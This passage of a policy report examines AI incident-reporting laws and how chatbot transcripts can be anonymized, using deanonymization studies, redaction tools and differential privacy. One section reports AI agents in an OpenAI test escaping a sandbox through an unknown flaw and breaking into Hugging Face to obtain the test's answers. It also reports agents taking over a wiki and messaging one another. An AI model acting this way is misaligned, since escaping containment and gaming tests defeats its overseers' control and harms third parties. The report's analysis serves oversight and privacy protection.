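| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to an authority if danger is imminent | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether use was internal | Exempt from public records law; nothing on transcripts | Anonymized annual totals from 2027 |
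| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours in New York; state agency | Little more than a date and a summary | No transcript required | No individual user's record |
| California SB 243 | None; the report covers ordinary operation | Annually from July 2027; Office of Suicide Prevention | Number of crisis referrals; protocols | No identifiers or personal information | The reported data |
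| OECD framework | AI incident or hazard | None; whoever adopts the framework | 29 criteria, seven mandatory | Depends on the adopter | Depends on the adopter |

### Harm to one person

The nurse's case doesn't meet any of the American tests. Bad advice about tablets isn't a theft of model weights, a catastrophe or a deception of the developer. It isn't a "loss of control" either, because although one bodily injury is enough in that category, a chatbot that answers a question badly is still under its developer's control in any ordinary sense. The case wouldn't appear in the annual report under SB 243, which doesn't include individual cases.

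The same is true of much worse outcomes. Suppose a user in California dies by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot that never mentioned a helpline. That failure would breach the operator's duties under SB 243, which lets people injured by a breach sue. But the operator's annual report would show only the referrals the chatbot did make. SB 53 would require the developer to report the death only if it fitted one of the four categories, and it probably wouldn't.

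In Europe, Article 73 would cover a chatbot used for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, but not usually one that answers the nurse's question at home. The Code of Practice might close some of this gap. It applies to the model regardless of its use, and its 15-day category includes serious harm to "a person's health (mental and/or physical)". If the nurse's chatbot ran on one of the largest models and the model's provider had signed the Code, her hospital stay could be reportable on a plain reading.

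It may not work that way. Article 55 addresses systemic risk, and one hospital stay isn't systemic. The draft guidance counts hospitalisation as serious harm but expressly doesn't cover general-purpose models. And the deadline starts running only when the company learns that its model was involved, which won't happen if the nurse tells her doctor but not the company.

A high threshold also has a practical justification. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which is 1,500 people per million users every week. A regulator could not investigate them all, and reporting each one would send the government an enormous amount of very private text. The draft guidance also says that too broad a duty would overwhelm authorities with reports that need no action.

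But this is a reason to exclude conversations that only show risk, and the nurse was actually harmed. The FDA already manages with a reporting threshold of serious injury to a single patient. The AI laws could similarly require a report for each death or hospital stay that a chatbot may have contributed to, and only annual counts of the rest.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Arnold and Llerena, the researchers switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking and put the AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. The agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get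 the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required a report of this incident but may not require one for future incidents. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents like this.

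The best argument that OpenAI owed a report rests on the Code. OpenAI signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that companies must report within five days. Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle", which should include testing. The Act is a weaker basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was never released. The definition in Article 3(49) also doesn't mention cyberattacks, so a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the four listed harms. A company that signed the Code could therefore owe a report under it but not under the Act.

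American law was no clearer. Only California's law was in force at the time, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach could fall only under its fourth category, deception of the developer. They find each part of that definition open to argument. The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't clear that they tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. The damage was small, which makes a "materially increased catastrophic risk" hard to prove.

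The public's information came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's statements and an investigation that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published in August. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish the report it received. In late July, Arnold and Llerena listed more than a dozen questions that were still unanswered, including how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warning signs. Very few of the answers would involve anyone's private life, since OpenAI's own staff had set up the test.

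Two other OpenAI incidents showed that the reporting threshold is unclear. Outside researchers discovered that in the spring, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, where they posted about 18,000 times and passed messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and later filed a report with the Commission, which The Next Web called the first serious incident report since the Commission's enforcement powers began. Nothing was stolen and nobody could show measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any. For the second incident, known as RubyGems, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. It adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident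 has to be.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It soon used its power to request documents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic over its model's access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

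Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Such monitoring could affect users who had nothing to do with either incident, because companies do it partly by scanning people's conversations.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Months after the first disclosures, the Commission was still asking for the number of incidents, which it would have known if a report on each one had been required. Companies can provide all of this information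 without giving the Commission any user's conversations.

### Confidential reports and the public

Companies are more likely to admit a failure if the admission isn't immediately made public. Arnold and Llerena describe a perverse effect of voluntary disclosure, in which the companies that reveal the most attract the most scrutiny, while less cooperative ones escape it. They suggest letting companies anonymize and combine some reports, so that nobody is punished for looking for problems. Security is another reason for confidentiality. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a previously unknown flaw, and an early public report with the technical details would have shown attackers how to use it too.

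When an incident involves a user, privacy is the strongest reason to keep the report confidential. Confidentiality also makes it reasonable to require more detail. If every report became public, a rule requiring the "inputs used" would in effect make users' conversations public after an accident.

The objection is that outsiders can't check the regulator or the company. When OpenAI reported the wiki incident, the Commission confirmed that it had the report but wouldn't say when it had arrived. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", so without that date the public can't tell whether OpenAI complied or whether the Commission was lenient. Arnold and Llerena also stress how much outsiders contributed after the Hugging Face breach. Within days, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies worked through the public facts and asked questions that officials could then pursue. Civil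 society organisations made a related complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

Confidentiality rules can also keep reports from other officials who could use them. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws limit what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. If an Illinois agency receives a surprising result about a dangerous model, that result has limited value unless the federal officials responsible for national security also see it.

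The arguments for confidentiality apply to different parts of a report. Security can justify keeping a flaw secret until someone fixes it, and privacy can justify withholding the nurse's messages permanently. Neither justifies hiding that a report exists, which product it concerns or when the company filed it. The need to encourage candour might justify that, since a company may prefer that nobody knows it reported anything. But a company that must report by law needs less encouragement than one that volunteers, and the FDA has named manufacturers in its public device reports for decades while still receiving nearly all of those reports from them.

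## Whether a conversation can be made anonymous

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies redact their incident reports, and California has promised the public "anonymized" summaries. Neither specifies how much information must be removed before a record no longer identifies anyone.

A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or email address, points to one person on its own. An indirect identifier, such as a job, age or town, does so only in combination with other details. The nurse may never have typed her name, so her transcript might contain no direct identifiers, but it still reveals her sex, age, job and town, and that she has twins.

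Redaction means deleting or blacking out parts of a record. Pseudonymization means replacing names with codes while somebody keeps the key that links each code to a person. A record is anonymized only if nobody can reasonably work out who it is about, and a redacted or coded record may fall well short of that.

### The American and European tests

US health privacy rules offer two ways to de-identify a record, both in 45 CFR 164.514. Under the "Safe Harbor" method, an organisation removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what is left to identify the person. Under the "Expert Determination" method, someone with statistical training considers who will receive the record and what else they could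 reasonably find out, and decides that the risk of identification is "very small", a term the rules don't define numerically.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, sex and date of birth are together enough to single out about 87% of Americans. Safe Harbor deals well with this well-known danger by removing the date of birth and most of the ZIP code. But its list has no entry for jobs or children, so the nurse's record would lose her town and keep "nurse", "thirties" and "twins".

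Under the GDPR, information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means "reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, the time and the available technology. The regulation has no list of identifiers to remove. Coded data normally counts as personal data, because somebody holds the key.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case in which the recipient of coded data didn't have the key. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money in a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that whether coded comments are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people who wrote them. But the Board's duty to tell people where their comments would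 go didn't depend on what Deloitte could work out, because it arose when the Board collected the comments and knew who everyone was.

Under this ruling, the nurse's coded transcript could be personal data for the provider but not for an outside investigator who has no realistic way to identify her. Publishing the transcript would remove that distinction, because its readers would then include her colleagues and neighbours.

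### How many people fit the description

A rough calculation shows how little it takes to single her out. Suppose that 13% of the town's 12,000 residents are in their thirties, half of those are women, 3% of those women are nurses, and 3% of those nurses have twins. These shares are invented, and multiplying them treats the traits as independent of one another:

12,000 × 0.13 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.7

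People's traits are linked. Most nurses are women, for example, and a town with a hospital has more nurses than one without. So the true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower, but it won't be in the hundreds.

A town like this would have 0.7 such people on average. Since the nurse exists, 0.7 is also roughly the expected number of *other* people who fit her description, so there is about a 50% chance that she is the only one. Someone who found everyone who fits and picked one at random would name her about 72% of the time.

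| Details left in the record | Expected number of people who fit |
|---|---|
| Woman, thirties, nurse, twins, town | 0.7 |
| Woman, thirties, nurse, town | 23 |
| Woman, thirties, twins, town | 23 |
| Woman, thirties, town | 780 |
| Woman, thirties, nurse, twins, a state of 6 million people | 350 |

Replacing the town with the state makes the person harder to identify than deleting the mention of either the job or the twins does, which is a point in favour of Safe Harbor.

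Computer scientists turned this kind of counting into a standard called k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it belongs to at least k records. With k = 10, each person shares their combination with at least nine others. The standard counts only records in the dataset, so if a regulator publishes 500 incidents and only one involves a nurse with twins, k is 1 even if the state has many such nurses. To reach k = 10, the regulator would have to make that record less specific, for example by changing "nurse" to "health worker" and omitting the twins, until at least nine other records matched it.

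Even then, k-anonymity can fail. Suppose all ten people in a group went to hospital after stopping their medicine. A colleague who knows that the nurse is one of the ten learns what happened to her without knowing which record is hers.

The larger problem for chatbots is that someone must decide in advance which details count as identifiers. A form with six columns has at most six, but any sentence in a transcript could be one, such as a complaint about night shifts, a mention of a car that broke down in May, or a phrase the nurse always uses. Two people's three-month conversations will almost never match, so an unedited collection of them has a k of 1.

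### What strangers can work out from text

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each username. Within days, reporters at *The New York Times* traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had looked up local services and several people with her surname. Linking all of a person's searches under one number made users easier to identify. AOL withdrew the data, but other people had already copied it.

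Language models with web search can now cheaply link some redacted interviews to the people who gave them. The best evidence comes from a set of interviews that resemble chatbot conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI system asked professionals how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model classified 24 of them as discussing published work, and an AI agent linked six of those to specific publications. Some of these were dissertations, which have only one author, so the link points to one person. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

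Li told Anthropic the next day. The company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their agent named 11, and the researchers judged by hand that nine of the names were right, though they couldn't be certain because nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities. They also tested the agent on people whose identities they knew: 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify the users. It correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each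 attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The people in both samples were easier to identify than average, because scientists publish papers under their own names and people who link a forum account to their real name aren't trying to stay anonymous. When Wen and Li extended the test to all 1,250 interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

Wen and Li then built a test with known answers from 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had a web page. They used a model to write an invented interview for each person that included real details about the person's life. The most accurate models identified 47–48% of the people. For six of the models, 89–97% of the names they gave with high confidence were correct. Without web search, three models whose weights anyone can download still identified 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

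The success rate ranges from about 3% to 67%, depending largely on how much the person has already put online. The nurse probably has no publications or personal website, so a stranger with an AI agent might well fail to identify her. But none of these studies tested readers who already know the person, such as her manager or a former partner, and she has most reason to fear them. They can recognise a nurse with twins who was in hospital in June without searching online, so their success rate could be far higher.

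Misidentifications also do harm. Each of the 25 wrong answers on Hacker News pointed to a person who had nothing to do with the account. If the text had been a conversation about an illness, the illness would have been wrongly attributed to a stranger.

These results also affect the European legal test, which depends on cost, time and technology. An investigation that once took a skilled person hours now costs a few dollars at most, so more methods of identification are "reasonably likely to be used" than in 2006. On one set of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because "Mini" models are the cheap ones. Even so, nobody can take back a transcript once it is published, and one that is safe to publish this year may not be safe in three years.

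### How much people give away

The interviews are only a substitute for real conversations with chatbots. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues studied 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared by link and search engines had indexed. Software and a language model flagged 8,131 (8%) for revealing private information. About half of these included details that identified the user, 40% gave a location, and only 3% revealed health information.

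The 8% is probably a poor guide to private conversations. These users had all created links to share their conversations, and people are less likely to do that with a conversation about their marriage. The detection method agreed with expert reviewers 77.5% of the time, so the 8% is approximate even for this sample.

The pattern within conversations may carry over better. Long conversations were 2.5 times as likely as short ones to reveal something private, and 60% of the disclosures in long conversations came in the last quarter of the conversation. An investigator who publishes only the end of a conversation, to show the bad advice and what led up to it, may therefore be publishing the most revealing part.

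More text also makes a match easier. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts into two profiles, for 9,781 users, and asked a model to match the profiles using only what the users had written about films. When the model was set so that 90% of its answers were correct, it matched the profiles of 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A transcript of three messages is therefore much safer to publish than three months of messages, even if neither contains a name.

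### What automatic redaction misses

Most companies that publish conversations first run software that finds and masks names, phone numbers and similar details. The software makes mistakes even with these. The creators of WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, redacted it this way, yet *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) found phone numbers in 0.41% of the conversations, or about 4,000. Some of those numbers may belong to businesses. Tran and colleagues note that the owners of ShareGPT, another public collection, withdrew it because it contained social security numbers and other personal details.

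OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, is among the best of these tools. It is designed to detect eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that the filter found 98% of the personal details in a standard set of artificial examples. The chance that it misses at least one detail rises with the number of details in a conversation. If a conversation contains ten direct identifiers and the filter misses each one 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is about 18%.

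Performance also depends heavily on the type of text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a separate evaluation on 32 datasets, reports F1 scores, which combine the share of real identifiers a tool finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The filter scored 0.86 out of 1 on artificial personal data, 0.60 on customer support messages and 0.46 on artificial medical and legal text, which is the closest of the three to the nurse's conversation. It still did much better than two older tools.

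Even a filter with a perfect score wouldn't protect the nurse, because none of the eight categories covers a job, a family or an illness. It might remove her town as an address, but it would leave the rest. This is deliberate, since the filter's training often preserves context that isn't strongly tied to a person, according to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* by De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026). They warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and recommend keeping human reviewers for sensitive material such as medical text.

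OpenAI itself uses a customised version of the filter. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the replies. This is partly safety work, since one aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Cox saw leaked documents and real prompts, and some of the prompts contained such details. How often the filtering fails can't be determined from these leaked examples.

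Information shown alongside a conversation can also help identify the user. Above each prompt, the contractors could see a summary of what ChatGPT had stored about the user, which sometimes indicated what the person had used it for and where in the world they might live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). An incident investigator may need this summary, since a stored note can cause bad advice. Anyone who redacts the record has to check the whole log, not only the messages.

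Constantin also applies *EDPS v SRB* to the programme. OpenAI's duty to tell users who will receive their conversations doesn't depend on whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. The same would presumably apply to a provider that passes coded transcripts to incident investigators.

### Rewriting the details

Wen and Li measured how much protection standard masking gives. They chose 143 of their invented interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, and masked the names, places and other entities that a widely used tool detected. This changed less than half a percent of the text. The models' average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The models could identify people from ordinary phrasing, such as a description of a role together with a project and a period of time.

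Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, bringing the average down to 34%. Some models still named the right person, treating the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also be dangerous in an incident report. If an editor changed the length of the nurse's treatment from six months to ten days, the advice to stop might look sensible.

A more careful method first works out which details could identify the person and then rewrites only those. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes one such system, AURA. One model uses web search to find identifying details. Others mask them, write several possible replacements, and choose the version that reveals the least, breaking ties by how much useful content is kept. The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already traced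 to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, and used three different models as attackers.

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking | 26–40 | 96% |
| Earlier rewriting system | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |

This is a large improvement, although seven out of 53 is still too many for medical conversations. The loss of about a quarter of the useful detail is harder to judge. The researchers measured what a social scientist would want from an interview, such as how a person's background relates to their opinions. An AI failure may depend on one fact, which could easily be in the missing quarter.

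Replaying the rewritten conversation would show whether it still contains what caused the dangerous advice. If the model gives that advice less often to "a health worker on long-term treatment" than it did to the nurse, the editor has removed a detail that contributed to it.

### Publishing groups instead of cases

Another approach is to publish nothing about any individual. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, finds patterns in conversations without staff having to read them. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

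An analyst might then see a group called "questions about stopping prescribed medicine", with its size and a short description. If the minimum group size were 50 users, the nurse would be one of at least 50. This resembles k-anonymity and works well for learning what people ask about.

Grouping similar conversations and leaving out groups below a minimum size works less well for finding a new fault. If a chatbot has given dangerous advice to only 12 people, their conversations may be left out because the group is too small, or they may be placed in a larger group whose description doesn't mention the advice. Lowering the minimum would reveal the fault sooner but would also make it easier to recognise someone.

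A minimum group size doesn't guarantee anonymity either. The model that writes the description might include a detail from one conversation, and the model that checks the description might miss it. Someone who wanted to learn about the nurse could also submit 49 fake conversations similar to hers, creating a group of 50 with only one real person in it.

In 2025, researchers at Google published Urania, a successor they designed to close these gaps. It adds random noise when it forms the groups and when it selects keywords for them. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the keywords, so it can't leak the conversations. This will tend to make the descriptions vaguer.

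### Differential privacy

Urania's guarantee is a form of differential privacy, the same technique that can protect counts of security incidents. It has an exact definition. Call the publishing procedure M. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one person's records. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, whichever of the two comes first, and for every set S of possible results:

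Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Removing any one person's data hardly changes the chance of any particular result. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much that chance can change, and a smaller ε means more privacy.

Suppose 400 people, including the nurse, went to hospital last year after following a chatbot's advice. Without her, the count would be 399. A regulator can satisfy the definition by drawing the noise from the bell-like Laplace distribution with a spread of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published figure is off by two on average and is within ten of the true count more than 99% of the time.

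Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, no published figure is more than about 1.65 times as likely with the nurse in the data as without her. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that she was among the 400 could be at most 62% sure after reading the figure. This limit holds whatever else the neighbour knows and whatever tools become available later, which no form of redaction can guarantee.

The protection weakens with each count published about the same people, because the values of ε add up. Ten such counts, each with ε = 0.5, have a combined ε of 5, and e^5 is about 148. A regulator therefore has to plan how many figures it will publish.

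The same definition rules out a faithful account of one person's case. The regulator might want to publish this finding: "The model told a nurse to stop a long course of treatment, although she had mentioned its length three days earlier." Without her record, it would have no reason to publish this. But with ε = 0.5, the procedure would have to be at least 61% as likely to publish that sentence without her record as with it. A regulator that met this condition would regularly describe failures that never happened, and readers could learn nothing from its reports. Raising ε enough to avoid this would mean giving up the privacy protection.

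Li, Wen and Li found the same problem in practice. They tested a method that rewrites text word by word under a differential privacy guarantee. With ε = 10 for each word, which is very weak protection in theory, the attackers identified nobody, but the rewritten text kept none of the useful detail. Raising ε to 140 weakened the guarantee further. The text then kept 59% of the detail, and the attackers identified between four and ten of the 53 people, which is worse than AURA on both measures.

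A differentially private report can still describe a fault that has hurt many people. If 400 users had received the same bad advice for the same reason, the report could include this, because its text would be the same without any one of them. It can't describe a failure that depended on one person's unusual circumstances.

De-identification doesn't have to be perfect if the readers are few and under legal obligations. A US court relied partly on this reasoning when it ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs in litigation. A conversation that anyone can read needs much better de-identification.

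### When the press has already named the user

Redaction protects a user only if readers don't already know whose conversation it is. Suppose the local newspaper names the nurse and reports that she went to hospital after a chatbot told her to stop taking her tablets. A regulator's report on "an adult who stopped a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice" is then obviously about her, even though it omits her age, job, twins and town.

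The report could still hurt her by revealing details that weren't in the newspaper. She might have told the chatbot about a period of depression or an argument with her manager. Readers who already know her name would connect every new detail to her.

The identifying information can also come later. A transcript that looks anonymous in March may become identifiable in June, when the nurse gives an interview. Li raises a similar concern about the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, some of whom described unpublished work that anyone will be able to look up once it appears.

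The legal tests partly account for this. A company that has seen the newspaper article may have "actual knowledge" that readers can identify the nurse, in which case removing the 18 identifiers isn't enough. An expert would have to include the article in the information readers could reasonably find. Under the GDPR, an ordinary web search is plainly a means people are likely to use.

The worst cases are the most likely to be publicized. Families who sue over a death usually do so under their own names, and journalists report what the complaint says about the user. Anonymization is therefore least effective for the incidents that the public most wants explained. The editor of a report on such a case has to compare it with what is already public. If a newspaper has printed that a nurse has twins, deleting her mention of them protects nobody, and the editor's time is better spent on details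 that are still private, such as what she wrote about her manager.

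## Whose consent counts and what it can settle

Since no editing method can guarantee the nurse's anonymity, the obvious alternative is to ask her whether a regulator may publish her conversation. If she agrees, she has chosen to take the risk that details such as her twins and her town will identify her. But companies and lawyers use the word "consent" for several different things, and most of them don't involve asking her that question.

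### Terms, settings and specific consent

The nurse accepted the terms of service when she opened her account. She may later have chosen a setting, such as whether the provider can train models on her chats. After the incident, someone could also ask her to consent to one stated use of one conversation. These agreements differ in how much she knew, how freely she could refuse and whether she can still change her mind. The GDPR covers all three by requiring consent to be informed, specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give.

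A ChatGPT user sued OpenAI, claiming that it had wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that she had consented to its terms and privacy policy, which state that users' prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

That may be a good defence to a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence of what the user expected, because "third parties" could mean an advertising company, a safety regulator or a newspaper. In Nissenbaum's terms, she has agreed to a flow of information without the recipient being specified.

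Most users don't read the privacy policy. For *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 23.7% had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms. About 40% had heard that a developer's staff might read users' chats, although 91% thought it possible once the researchers described it. Over 70% of the sample had a degree, so the general public probably knows no more. Users who refuse the terms can't use the product, and closing an account later doesn't retrieve information the company has already passed on.

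A setting is better in principle, because the user can refuse and keep the service, but few people use the settings they have. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 28.9% knew that they could opt out of having their chats used for training, and 7.1% (15 people) had done so. More than a third wrongly believed that opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from them. When most people don't know a setting exists, their settings mainly reflect the company's default.

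A provider could offer a more useful setting for incidents, off by default: "If this chatbot's advice may have harmed me, an independent investigator can read the conversation." Like an organ donor card, it would let people decide calmly in advance, and it would still apply if they later became too ill to answer. But if the nurse turns it on in January, she can't know what she will have told the chatbot by June. That uncertainty is tolerable if one investigator will read the conversation in confidence, but much less tolerable if the conversation will be made public.

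Specific consent after the incident solves this, because the user can read the exact text and learn who will receive it. Whether she is free to refuse depends on who asks. The provider is a poor choice to ask her, since she may be thinking of suing it or worry about losing an account that holds years of her notes. An independent body could ask her instead.

A user can withdraw her consent before publication, but withdrawing it afterwards does very little. The GDPR obliges a company that has published personal data to take reasonable steps to tell others to erase their copies, but copies can outlive the original, as copies of AOL's search logs did. The risk can also grow after she agrees, so an honest consent form would include a warning that identifying people is getting easier.

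### What users accept

Even combined, the safeguards in the survey by Tran and colleagues didn't win people's approval. The estimated appropriateness rating is about 41 out of 100, which is below neutral, when a hospital receives the conversations, the user was asked for consent in advance, and somebody has anonymized the text and removed identifying details.

In the survey, scenarios in which users were told that their data had been collected scored almost the same as those in which they were asked first. The 0.4-point gap could be due to chance and was far smaller than the drop when users weren't told. Perhaps people mind secrecy more than having no choice. But the scenarios said only that users had been asked for consent, not whether they had agreed. Respondents could have imagined refusing and having their data shared anyway, so the survey doesn't measure how people feel about sharing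 they have approved.

### Why mandatory reports don't wait for consent

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, including consent and legal obligation. If the AI Act requires a provider to report an incident, the provider can send the personal data necessary for the report whether or not the user agrees. Asking for consent would be misleading, because a refusal would change nothing. The provider should normally still tell the user how it is using the data. American hospitals also send medical device reports without the patient's authorization.

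Health data needs a further justification under Article 9, which bans its use unless an exception applies. The public health exception expressly covers the safety of medical devices, so a report about a medical device fits easily. A report about an ordinary chatbot fits less well and might have to rely on the exception for "substantial public interest", which requires a law that is proportionate and includes specific safeguards for the people concerned. The AI Act's reporting rules don't mention transcripts, so a lawyer could reasonably question whether they are specific enough to cover the nurse's medical history.

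A company that reports voluntarily has a harder time justifying the disclosure because it can't claim a legal obligation. It might claim a "legitimate interest" in safety, but that doesn't lift the ban on using health data. The user's explicit consent is often the simplest solution.

Consent matters most when someone wants to publish a user's messages. No AI incident rule in Europe or the United States requires anyone to publish them, so the publisher needs another justification, and the user's consent is usually the best one.

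### Users in crisis

Consent depends on being able to weigh a decision, and some of the most serious incidents involve people who temporarily can't. A user with delusions may even be eager to publish. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people, two of whom felt a need to share their delusional discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. If an investigator had asked either of them for permission to publish at that point, a "yes" might have been a symptom of the delusion.

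The safest course is to ask again after the user has recovered and publish nothing until then. A refusal during the crisis should stand in the meantime, because waiting doesn't harm the user and publication can't be undone. If the law requires a confidential report, it can go ahead without either answer. The GDPR also allows the use of health data to protect somebody's vital interests when that person can't consent. This could justify using the data to send an ambulance, but not to issue a press release.

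### Children

On 13 October 2026, a parent in Hawaii filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16. It was one of 13 complaints against the company covered that week in Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, and that children can open an account by giving their names, stating that they are at least 13 and clicking "Continue", without anyone contacting a parent. If a court accepts these allegations, a provider could hardly cite a child's click as permission to share anything.

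European law requires a parent's authorization when an online service relies on the consent of a child under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13.

A parent's consent to publishing a child's conversation is more troubling than a parent's consent to an account, because the child is the one affected by publication. A 12-year-old's messages about self-harm could still be online when she applies for jobs at 22. The parent may also appear in the conversation, perhaps as the reason the child was unhappy. A cautious rule would require both the parent and the child to agree, and would keep the child's own words private until she is old enough to decide for herself. A parent who wants to warn other families can still describe what happened.

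### People named in the chat

The woman who wrote to a chatbot about her husband's drinking can consent for herself but not for him. An editor can ask for his permission too, or remove the passages about him if the explanation still makes sense without them.

If he is violent, asking him could put her in danger, because he would learn from the request that she has been discussing him with a chatbot. When a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that users had deleted, NNEDV, an American charity for abuse survivors, warned in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) that the order could increase the risk to survivors. An editor should therefore ask the user whether it is safe to contact anyone else, and accept a "no" without asking for proof.

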